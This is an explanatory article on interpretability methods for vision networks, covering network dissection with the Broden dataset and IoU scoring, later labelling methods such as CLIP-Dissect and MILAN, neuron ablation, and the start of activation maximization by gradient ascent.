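# Network dissection, activation maximization and ablation: labelling, grouping and testing neurons in vision networks

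## What does the method set out to learn about a vision network?

Network dissection, activation maximization and ablation are methods for studying individual neurons in neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Network dissection labels a neuron with a word such as "bed" or "tree" by comparing where the neuron fires with where that object appears in images. Activation maximization produces a synthetic image that makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible. Ablation switches the neuron off so researchers can measure what the network gets wrong without it. Many researchers also group neurons that respond to the same thing and switch off a whole group at once.

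The methods described here try to find out what a neuron in a vision network responds to, and whether that response affects the network's answer. Nobody writes down the rules such a network uses to recognize a bedroom. Training adjusts its weights automatically, from examples, until it gives the right answers. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) reports that VGG-16, a widely studied classifier, has 138 million learned weights and uses 19.6 billion arithmetic operations. Researchers can read every weight exactly and still not know what most of them are for. The methods start with the neuron because it is a natural piece of the network to examine.

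### From pixels to activation maps

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms. In AlexNet, for example, a 2012 network that appears in many of the experiments, the first layer contains 96 filters, each a small template of weights 11 pixels wide and 11 high. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. A large total means that the patch resembles the template. The network then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The result is the filter's activation map, a grid of 55 × 55 numbers that are high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere.

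The second layer does the same thing, except that it reads the 96 activation maps of the first layer instead of the pixels. Its filters therefore pick out patterns of patterns. In general, the activation of neuron *k* at position *p* is

$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{q} w_{k,c}(q)\,a_c(p+q)\Big)$$

Here *c* runs over the neurons of the layer below, *q* runs over the positions in a small window, the *w*'s are learned weights and *b* is a learned constant, the bias. Taking the maximum with zero replaces negative totals with zero. After some layers, a "pooling" step keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 maps of 13 × 13 values each. Two layers of 4,096 hidden units come next, and each unit outputs a single number rather than a map. A final layer converts their output into a probability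 for every class.

A neuron here is one whole filter together with its map, so conv5 of AlexNet has 256 neurons, each of which outputs 169 values for every image. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, point out that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position within it, and many papers use "unit" to avoid the ambiguity.

Each of those values depends on only part of the image. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the size of that part by covering small patches of a photograph, about 5,000 in all, one at a time and recording how much the neuron's activation changed. After the last pooling step, a neuron's connections cover a square 195 pixels wide, but the area that affected its activation was about 72 pixels wide on average. That is roughly a third of the image's width, large enough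 to contain a bed in the middle distance. In the early layers the area is far smaller, and neurons respond mostly to colours and simple elements such as lines.

### What it means to detect a bed

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained an AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training photographs were labelled only with the name of the scene, such as "bedroom" or "youth hostel", with no beds marked. Yet the photographs on which neuron 115 in conv5 fires most strongly show beds, and the high values in its activation map lie on top of them.

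Calling this neuron a bed detector can mean loosely that it fires more for beds than for other things, or strictly that there is some level of firing that beds nearly always reach and nothing else does. Most of the neurons in this literature fall somewhere between the two. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in a VGG-16 scene classifier that fires on airplanes, although nobody trained it to find them. On a separate collection of object photographs, a simple cut-off on its activation told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, which is well above the 50% expected from guessing but still wrong about one time in seven.

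Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, apply a strict standard for calling a neuron an object detector. An earlier test took the 60 images that excite a neuron most and checked whether more than 75% of them showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activations on 721,536 photographs, of which the top 60 are about one in 12,000. A neuron could therefore pass the test as a bed detector but fail to respond to most of the beds in the collection. When Gale and colleagues counted misses and false alarms over all the images, even the most selective neurons did badly on one or the other, and they concluded that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

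Part of this is a dispute about the word "detector". A neuron can be a poor detector by itself and still provide useful evidence, because the next layer receives its output along with that of 255 others. But the result limits what we can conclude from a label. The label "bed" on neuron 115 means that beds tend to activate it strongly, but doesn't indicate how many beds it misses.

### One neuron through the four steps

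To label a neuron, a researcher runs the network on images in which people have outlined the beds, lamps, walls and so on, and looks for the concept whose outlines best match the places where the neuron fires. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. This replaces an impression from a handful of photographs with a measurement over tens of thousands. The label is limited by the concept bank, the fixed list of concepts the method can choose from. Suppose neuron 115 really responds to pillows, or to any broad surface covered in cloth. If the bank has no entry for that, "bed" could easily get the highest score.

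Activation maximization generates an image to show what a neuron responds to. Photographs may not settle this, because some objects often appear together, as beds and pillows do. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the example of a neuron whose top-activating images all show a dog with a tennis ball, so the neuron might respond to the dog, the ball or both. Activation maximization starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that raise the neuron's activation. If the image for neuron 115, labelled "bed", showed only pillows, the label would be in doubt. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce patterns that no person can read. Researchers add constraints to make the image look more natural, but then some of what they see comes from the constraints. A single image can also miss things, because a neuron may respond to several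 kinds of picture that look nothing like each other.

The method also aims to find any other neurons that respond to the same kind of thing as neuron 115. In the scene network that Zhou and colleagues examined in 2014, six neurons responded to lamps, each to a different type, and fifteen responded to buildings. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for grouping neurons, starts from the observation that several neurons can capture the same visual feature and one neuron can encode several distinct features. Grouping matters for the next step because, if five other neurons also respond to beds, removing one may have little noticeable effect. But a shared label can hide real differences. The 2014 network had nine neurons for people, tuned to people at different sizes or doing different things, and the later layers may well use them for different purposes.

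Zhou and colleagues switched off neuron 115 by setting its weights and bias to zero, so that it contributed nothing for any image, and did not retrain the network. They then tested the network on 200 new photographs of each kind of scene. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms fell sharply, so the network relied on this neuron for those scenes. It is harder to say whether the network relied on it to detect beds, since removing a neuron that detects pillows would probably have had a similar effect. If accuracy had not fallen at all, the neuron might have been useless, or other neurons might have compensated for its loss.

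### Firing on beds and being used for beds

The central question, which Bau and colleagues pose using trees as an example, is whether a neuron's firing on trees is a spurious correlation or the neuron has a causal role in how the network handles trees. "Causal" here means only that changing the neuron's output changes the network's output.

The method sets out to learn whether beds in the image activate the neuron and whether the neuron affects the network's answer. Labels and synthetic images provide evidence about the first question, and ablation provides evidence about the second. Either can be true without the other. Neuron 115 might fire reliably on beds while the later layers give it almost no weight, so the label would be accurate but the neuron would have little effect on the answer. Or the later layers might use it mainly as evidence against "kitchen", a use most people wouldn't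 guess from the label.

There is good evidence that the network as a whole uses beds to recognise bedrooms. In the 2014 work, Zhou and colleagues took photographs that their network classified correctly and deleted objects one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal hurt the correct answer least, until the network got the scene wrong. The objects that survived to the end were roughly the least that the network needed. For bedrooms, the bed survived in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. This connects beds to the answer "bedroom", but it is of limited help because it doesn't show how the network gets from one to the other. The information about the bed could be carried by one neuron, by twenty, or by a faint pattern across all 256.

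Even a successful ablation leaves some doubt about what a neuron detects. Bau describes a neuron in VGG-16 that fires on people wearing hats. Removing it makes the network less accurate on baseball fields and construction sites, which strongly suggests that the network can no longer detect caps and helmets. Bau still calls such evidence "circumstantial", because a classifier outputs only the name of a scene, so researchers can't check directly which objects it has stopped detecting. This is partly why Bau went on to study networks that generate images, where researchers can switch off the "tree" neurons and see whether the trees disappear from the picture.

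### Where the steps come from

Much of this comes from neuroscience. Physiologists have long characterized brain cells by their preferred stimulus, the one that makes a cell fire most. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. In 2005 Rodrigo Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in a human patient that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her printed name. Feucht and Bau note, however, that Gabriel Kreiman, one of Quiroga's co-authors, now doubts that line of work, and most neuroscientists think perception depends on patterns across large populations of cells.

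Ablation descends from the study of brain lesions, where researchers infer what a region does from what a patient or an animal can no longer do. In a well-known parable by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, a surgeon removes all of a man's "mother cells", and afterwards the man cannot describe his mother, though he can still talk about the red dress she wore. Some work on artificial networks keeps the medical term. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes "lesioning" the units that respond selectively to faces or to scenes, which means setting their outputs to zero, and measuring which categories the network then recognizes less accurately. Artificial networks are much easier to study this way than brains, because researchers can test every neuron on every image and undo the lesion afterwards.

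A 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues shaped much of what researchers set out to learn about vision networks. They trained a network on 2.4 million photographs from 205 kinds of scene and hired online workers to look at the 60 images that activated each neuron most strongly. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and said whether the theme was simple, like a colour, or complex, like an object. For about 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme. Many of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, after pooling, detected objects even though the training labels named only scenes, but 115 did not. The number of neurons devoted to an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a separate set of scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling one kind of scene from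 another. This suggests that training produces detectors for objects that help with the task, but the correlation is across object types and does not show what any individual neuron contributes.

The other steps developed separately. Dumitru Erhan proposed activation maximization in 2009. In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, replaced the hired workers with an automatic comparison against outlined images. They called the interpretable neurons found up to then "just a hint", and later studied the neurons' causal role. Ablation joined the method through a separate argument about whether selective neurons matter to a network's accuracy.

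Researchers have combined the steps to suit their questions. Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, applied dissection and activation maximization to the same three networks, which outline tumours in brain scans. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) includes labelling neurons and sorting them under broader headings, so a neuron for horns goes under "head", then "body parts". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats each label as a hypothesis and adds a separate stage to check it. Massidda and Bacciu probably came closest to using all four steps, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They labelled neurons, grouped them by the relations between their labels in WordNet, a large database of word meanings, and then ablated whole groups to see which scenes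 the network could no longer identify. For pictures, they used the photographs that most strongly activated the neurons rather than synthetic images.

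## How does network dissection give a neuron a concept label?

Network dissection treats a neuron as a crude tool for outlining things in images, and labels it with the concept it outlines best. It applies a cut-off to the neuron's activation map and compares the resulting outline with outlines people have drawn. The network needs no retraining. Many later labelling methods keep the general plan of the 2017 version by Bau and colleagues but replace one or two parts.

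### The Broden dataset

The comparison needs images labelled to show where each concept appears. No single collection covered everything from colours to whole scenes, so Bau and colleagues merged five collections into Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which has six kinds of concept.

| Kind | Example | Number of concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
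| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197, which is less than the sum of the six counts, perhaps because some words belong to more than one kind. People supplied all the labels except the colours, for which a program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

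To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms and ignored words for position, so "left front cat leg" became "leg". They also blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, because a scene such as a street can't be outlined within it. A neuron therefore matches a scene label well only if it fires over most of the image. A neuron that fires only on the beds in bedrooms will match "bed" much better than "bedroom", even if it never fires in any other kind of room.

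### From an activation map to a score

The first step is to run the network on every image in Broden and record the neuron's activation at every position. The second is to choose the cut-off. For neuron *k*, network dissection uses the value $T_k$ that satisfies

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

over all positions in all the images, so only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations count as firing. Each neuron gets its own cut-off, since some neurons output much larger numbers than others. In conv5 of AlexNet, where a map has 169 positions, 0.5% works out at slightly less than one position per image. Most images contribute nothing and a few contribute a patch of several positions.

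A map of 13 × 13 values is far coarser than an outline drawn on the full image, so network dissection enlarges, or upsamples, the map before comparing the two. It places each value at the centre of the image region that feeds it and fills the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. It then applies the cut-off to the enlarged map, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ of the pixels in image *x* where the neuron counts as firing. The masks are smooth blobs, so they can cover a bed reasonably well but cannot follow the legs of a chair.

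The third step compares the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the label of concept *c*:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels where the neuron fires and the concept is present. The denominator counts the pixels where at least one of those is true. Both counts are summed over the dataset before the division, so each pair of neuron and concept gets one score instead of an average of scores for single images. The score for "bed" falls when the neuron fires in a photograph without a bed or doesn't fire on a bed, because both cases add pixels only to the denominator.

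The sums for a concept include only images with at least one label of the same kind, rather than the whole dataset. Otherwise a neuron that fires on cats would score lower for firing on a cat in a photograph from the texture collection, where nobody outlined the cats.

The neuron is labelled with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that score is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues call such a neuron a detector for the concept. A neuron may score above 0.04 for several concepts, but it gets only one label, so the results omit even a close runner-up. Bau and colleagues report that using other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in each network but not the networks' ranking.

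Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels, beds cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. That is almost three times the cut-off, although 60% of the neuron's region lies outside the beds and the neuron misses 87% of the bed area. An overlap of 154 pixels would have been enough to pass.

The 0.04 threshold is well above chance, even though it looks very lenient. If beds covered 5% of positions and a neuron fired on a random 0.5%, the expected IoU would be about 0.005. A neuron that barely passes is really associated with its concept, though often loosely.

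### A ceiling on the score

Since every neuron fires on the same share of positions, its highest possible score depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers. Call the neuron's share *a* and the concept's share *c*, and suppose that *c* is the larger. The overlap cannot be bigger than *a* and the combined area cannot be smaller than *c*, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{a}{c}$$

With *a* at 0.5%, the ceiling is 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of positions and 0.025 for one that covers 20%. The second ceiling is below the cut-off, so a neuron could fire only on that concept and still get no label. The largest concept that can pass covers 12.5% of positions. The true ceilings will differ because this calculation ignores upsampling and the restriction to certain images, both of which change the shares somewhat.

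The ceiling makes it risky to compare scores between concepts. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network than AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found a neuron for trains with an IoU of 0.293, while the best neuron for houses reached 0.142. The network may detect trains more precisely, but the gap could also come from how much area trains and houses cover in Broden.

IoU is more dependable for choosing between candidate labels for one neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a label. The first test deleted a random half of a correct label's marks, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The second doubled the correct label's marks by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful score should drop in both tests. IoU dropped for 94% of neurons in the first and for nearly all in the second, and was one of five scores to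 pass.

Their simplest example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. For a neuron that fires on the three pets, IoU scores "pet" at 1, "dog" at 0.67 and "animal" at 0.5, which is how most people would rank them. But IoU performed worse than scores that use the full range of activations. On neurons whose correct label was known, correlation separated right labels from wrong ones with a score of 0.88 out of 1, against 0.81 for IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that reducing activations to "firing" and "not firing" discards useful information, and that no single cut-off suits every neuron.

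### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked their labels on an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the check in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work. It started from the short descriptions that people had written for each neuron in the 2014 study. Raters first rejected the neurons whose descriptions did not fit. For each remaining neuron, raters saw one phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection, but the raters were not told which.

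| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons tested | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network dissection labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The labels are fairly good in the last convolutional layer and poor in the first. Bau and colleagues say the conv1 labels are poor because the colours and textures in Broden, the concept bank, match only a minority of the simple patterns found there. At conv5, raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels for texture neurons, compared with 75% for object neurons. The algorithm labelled one conv4 neuron "crosswalk", while people described it as responding to horizontal lines. Both descriptions could fit the same images, but the human one would also cover blinds and staircases.

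These percentages probably make the labels look better than they are. The 71% leaves out the 62 neurons in conv5 that raters had already rejected. More importantly, the raters saw only images on which the neuron fired strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this kind of test cannot detect a label that is too broad. If a neuron fires only on dogs, every highlighted region will also fit the word "animal". Raters also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), workers on the same crowd-work platform answered wrongly about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard".

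### How concepts change with depth

Human and automatic labels both show a broad shift from colours and textures in early layers to objects, parts and scenes in later ones. In the scene-trained AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that 55 of the 57 interpretable neurons in conv1 responded to colour or texture, and none to parts or scenes. In conv5, 114 of the 194 interpretable neurons responded to objects and another 37 to parts or scenes. This is consistent with each layer building on the one below.

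Deeper networks also had detectors for more concepts. ResNet's last convolutional layer had detectors for the most concepts, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on single objects, possibly because recognizing a kitchen requires detecting several objects. Width could explain part of the difference between architectures, since a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a concept. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of conv5 in a modified AlexNet, the number of concepts rose although accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts.

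The labels seem to reflect what a network has learned. Bau and colleagues dissected a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs and found almost no colour detectors, as expected for a network that never received colour as input. They also found that random mixtures of neurons match far fewer concepts than single neurons do, which is a reason to label neurons individually.

Labels can change during training. Zhou and colleagues followed two neurons in AlexNet that both matched "road" at first. One later became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. This makes sense because cars and airplanes usually stand on road or tarmac, but a fully trained "airplane" neuron may still respond partly to tarmac.

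### The 2020 revision: a model draws the outlines

Drawing outlines by hand is slow, and Broden's images are not always the kind that a network was built for. In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a separate network that labels what each pixel shows. The model was trained on ADE20K, a collection of scenes that people had outlined, but could then outline concepts in any picture. Bau and colleagues could therefore dissect a scene classifier using new photographs of scenes, and an image generator using the images it produced.

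The 2020 version of network dissection raised the share of activations that count as firing from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the maximum overlap score (intersection over union) for large concepts. A concept that covers 20% of positions can now reach 0.05, just above the unchanged 0.04 cut-off. Counts of detectors from the 2017 and 2020 versions are therefore not directly comparable.

The new version scores each neuron against 1,825 concepts, compared with Broden's 1,197, but 1,340 of them are halves of objects. To find neurons that specialize in parts, Bau and colleagues divided each of the 335 object classes into a top, bottom, left and right half and counted each half as a concept. Fewer than 500 concepts are ordinary objects, parts, materials and colours, and there are no scenes or textures, so the new version has a smaller vocabulary of ordinary words than Broden.

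The main test case was VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the neurons matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so the shift from simple to complex concepts continues within the last few layers. Many concepts matched more than one neuron.

Neuron 150, one of the 512, is the airplane neuron. Its mask overlaps the segmentation model's airplane mask with an IoU of 9.0%. The training data had no label for airplanes, only for scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", some of which contain no airplanes. Bau and colleagues measured the 85.6% accuracy mentioned earlier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of single objects, by predicting "airplane" whenever the neuron's highest activation was above 23.4.

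The neuron can have an IoU of only 9% and an accuracy of 85.6% because the two scores measure different things. IoU requires the neuron to cover the right pixels in crowded scenes, while the ImageNet test requires only one strong response anywhere in a picture with a large, central object. The accuracy is also "balanced", which gives the airplane images as much weight as all the others together, although airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the neuron had the same error rate on airplane images as on the others, then among 1,000 typical ImageNet pictures it would find one or two airplanes and raise about 144 false alarms.

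### What the segmentation model gets wrong

Using a model to draw the outlines adds another source of error. Compared with human outlines, the 2020 segmentation model's outlines had an average IoU of 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. These are averages over classes, so the model may do much better on common objects like beds and worse on rare ones. But for many concepts, the outlines used as the reference for labelling neurons match human outlines poorly.

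Random errors in the outlines mostly lower the scores, so some neurons miss a label they should have. Systematic errors are worse because they can produce a wrong label with a good score. If the segmentation model tends to mark bare runway as "airplane", a neuron that responds to runways would overlap with those marks and be labelled an airplane detector. Both networks could easily associate runways with airplanes, since they learned from similar photographs. For neuron 150, the ImageNet test helps to rule this out because it uses ImageNet's own labels instead of the segmentation model, but most neurons have had no such check.

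La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, measured how much the source of the outlines affects the labels. They labelled 512 neurons of a scene classifier twice on the same images, once with human outlines and once with outlines from a newer segmentation model. At the highest activations, the average IoU was similar (0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the model's), but only 56% of the concepts in the labels were the same. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player", while others were errors, such as vertical tanks that the model mislabelled as arcade machines.

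The choice of images can mislead in the same way. La Rosa and Gilpin took a network trained only to identify bird species and dissected it on ordinary scenes in which people had outlined the concepts. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, which is very high by the standards of this literature. But the bird photographs contain no pool tables, and the concept is irrelevant to the network's task. The neuron's activations did overlap with pool tables in the scenes, but that overlap doesn't help explain what the neuron does when the network processes bird photographs.

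### Loosening the concept bank

Network dissection can only label a neuron with a concept that somebody has outlined in images, or trained a segmentation model to outline. Researchers have loosened this limit mainly by combining existing concepts into formulas, writing a new description for each neuron, or using a model that connects images with arbitrary words.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) labels neurons with concepts combined by AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula's outline is computed pixel by pixel from the outlines of its concepts, so IoU works as before. There are too many formulas to test them all, so the search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten best of those, and repeats this up to a maximum length.

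On a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise was inevitable, because longer formulas give the search more ways to fit, but individual cases suggest that the formulas also correct mistakes. For example, neuron 106 responds to most sports fields, but the closest single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-part formula that included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields reached 0.17.

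Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and 31% belonged to polysemantic neurons, which fire for at least some unrelated concepts. Telling the two apart takes judgement, because a concept bank with missing labels can make a coherent neuron look polysemantic. For example, one neuron fires on vertical rails, but Broden has no label for these, so the neuron got the seemingly random formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

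MILAN, from Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, abandoned the fixed list and generated a phrase for each neuron. Hernandez and colleagues showed people the 15 images that most excited a neuron, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 neurons from seven networks and trained a captioning model on them. For a new neuron with active regions *E*, MILAN looks for the description *d* that maximizes

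$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe these regions with *d*. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.2, lowers the score of phrases that people use for many different neurons. Without it, the model tends to produce descriptions that are accurate but vague. For instance, a human annotator described one neuron as responding to text, when it responds specifically to text on screens.

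Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks whose neurons it had not trained on. MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions on four classifiers, while network dissection's labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25. This measure favours MILAN because it learned to write phrases like the human ones, whereas network dissection outputs a single word. MILAN also made mistakes that a fixed list of concepts would rule out. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes described the background instead of the highlighted region.

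Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided both the outlines and the human descriptions. They used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which converts a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers. If the text fits the picture, the two lists are similar. The method has three steps:

1. Take any set of images and any list of words, and use CLIP to score how well every word fits every image.
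2. Run the same images through the network under study and record one number per image for each neuron, usually the average of its activation map.
3. Compare the neuron's numbers with the scores of every word, and give the neuron the word whose pattern across the images is most similar.

The result depends heavily on how the third step measures similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead used a measure much like MILAN's. A word scores higher if it fits the images that strongly activate the neuron, and lower if it is likely to fit images in general. An image can belong partly to the strongly activating set, so there is no sharp cut-off.

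CLIP-Dissect's standard word list has 20,000 common English words, and labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested accuracy on the final layer of a scene classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. With the same images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right label to 58.05% of neurons, and network dissection did so for 43.82%. Final-layer neurons are an easy case, though, because training forces them to match a named class. People judged the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

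The same experiments show how much a label depends on the available words. CLIP-Dissect labelled the final-layer neurons of an ImageNet classifier with three different concept lists, using the same images each time. The similarity between its labels and the true class names was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with the 20,000 words and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names. Nobody knows the right list for a hidden neuron in advance, so a low score may be due to a missing word as easily as to a neuron with no clear meaning.

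In exchange for this freedom, CLIP-Dissect loses information about where the neuron fired, because it averages the activation map. If every bed in the images has a pillow on it, CLIP-Dissect has little basis for choosing between "bed" and "pillow", while network dissection can check which object's outline the activations fall on.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The original form of network dissection is now used mainly as a point of comparison, partly because outlining concepts in images takes a lot of work. Another reason, which *CoSy* (2024) points out, is that network dissection and compositional explanations are suited mainly to convolutional neurons, whereas many current vision networks are transformers.

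Researchers still label neurons by matching locations. La Rosa and Gilpin extended compositional explanations with a segmentation model that outlines whatever concepts a user types in. In their scene classifier, one neuron's label was made up of "trade name", "brand name" and similar words. The neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which were missing from the concept bank. After La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts, the label included them and the IoU rose. The user changes only the list of concepts and the search still picks the label, so it should leave out a bad suggestion.

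Most newer methods rely on language models. Describe-and-Dissect has one model describe the regions that excite a neuron and another summarize the descriptions. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop in which a language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the network under study processes them. The neuron's average activation on the pictures is the concept's score, which the language model uses to make its next proposal. After ten rounds, the concept with the highest score becomes the label. For one neuron, the first proposal was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more.

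A third group of methods uses agents, which are language models that can choose their own experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), the agent receives a summary of the four images that most strongly activate a neuron, then runs its own tests before choosing a label. If it has no answer after 25 rounds, it is prompted to give one. Its instructions, taken from an earlier agent called OpenMAIA, allow several concepts joined by "OR" when the neuron responds to more than one.

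It is not clear which of these methods is best. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a crowd study comparing the most popular ones on two vision networks, using images from the whole range of activations. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", performed best, ahead of the methods based on language models. The study came out before LINE. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE beats three other methods on the CoSy benchmark, but their main comparison does not include Linear Explanations.

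The benchmark, *CoSy*, does not reliably penalize labels that are too narrow. It generates pictures from a label and measures whether the neuron responds to them more than to other pictures, so a neuron that responds to all cats would do just as well with the label "black cat". CoSy's two scores are among those that failed the 2025 tests for this reason. On a separate measure based on correlation, LINE did best on the networks trained on ImageNet, but Describe-and-Dissect did better on both networks trained on scenes.

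Broden has stayed in use longer than the algorithm it was made for. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses Broden's images and outlines for 148 objects to study combinations of neurons instead of single ones. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) uses 103 concepts from Broden to test a method that hides part of an image and measures how the network's output changes.

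## How does activation maximization make a picture of what excites a neuron?

Unlike network dissection, activation maximization needs neither a concept bank nor a collection of photographs. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. Most later versions try to solve

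$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where *x* is the image, *a(x)* is the neuron's activation, *R(x)* is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Erhan and colleagues had no penalty. They searched only among images of a fixed length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without some limit of this kind, raising the contrast of an image could often raise the activation forever.

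### Gradient ascent on the pixels

The usual way to search is gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation and lowers the penalty.
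5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the activation stops rising.

In symbols, with a step size ε, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\left(\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the images in their dataset. They also maximized the neuron's total input before its final non-linear step, which helps with neurons that replace negative totals with zero. If random noise gives such a neuron a negative total, small changes to the image leave its output at zero, so the gradient of the output is also zero and can't be used to improve the image.

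Two small cases show what the search finds. Suppose first that the neuron is linear, so that $a(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and that the image must have length ρ. The best image is then the weight vector itself, rescaled:

$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

With two pixels, weights of 3 and 4, no bias and an image length fixed at 10, the best image is (6, 8), which gives an activation of 50. Putting all the brightness into the pixel with the larger weight, (0, 10), gives only 40. The gradient is the weight vector *w* everywhere, so practically any starting image leads to the same result. For a neuron in the first layer, the ideal picture is a scaled copy of its weights.

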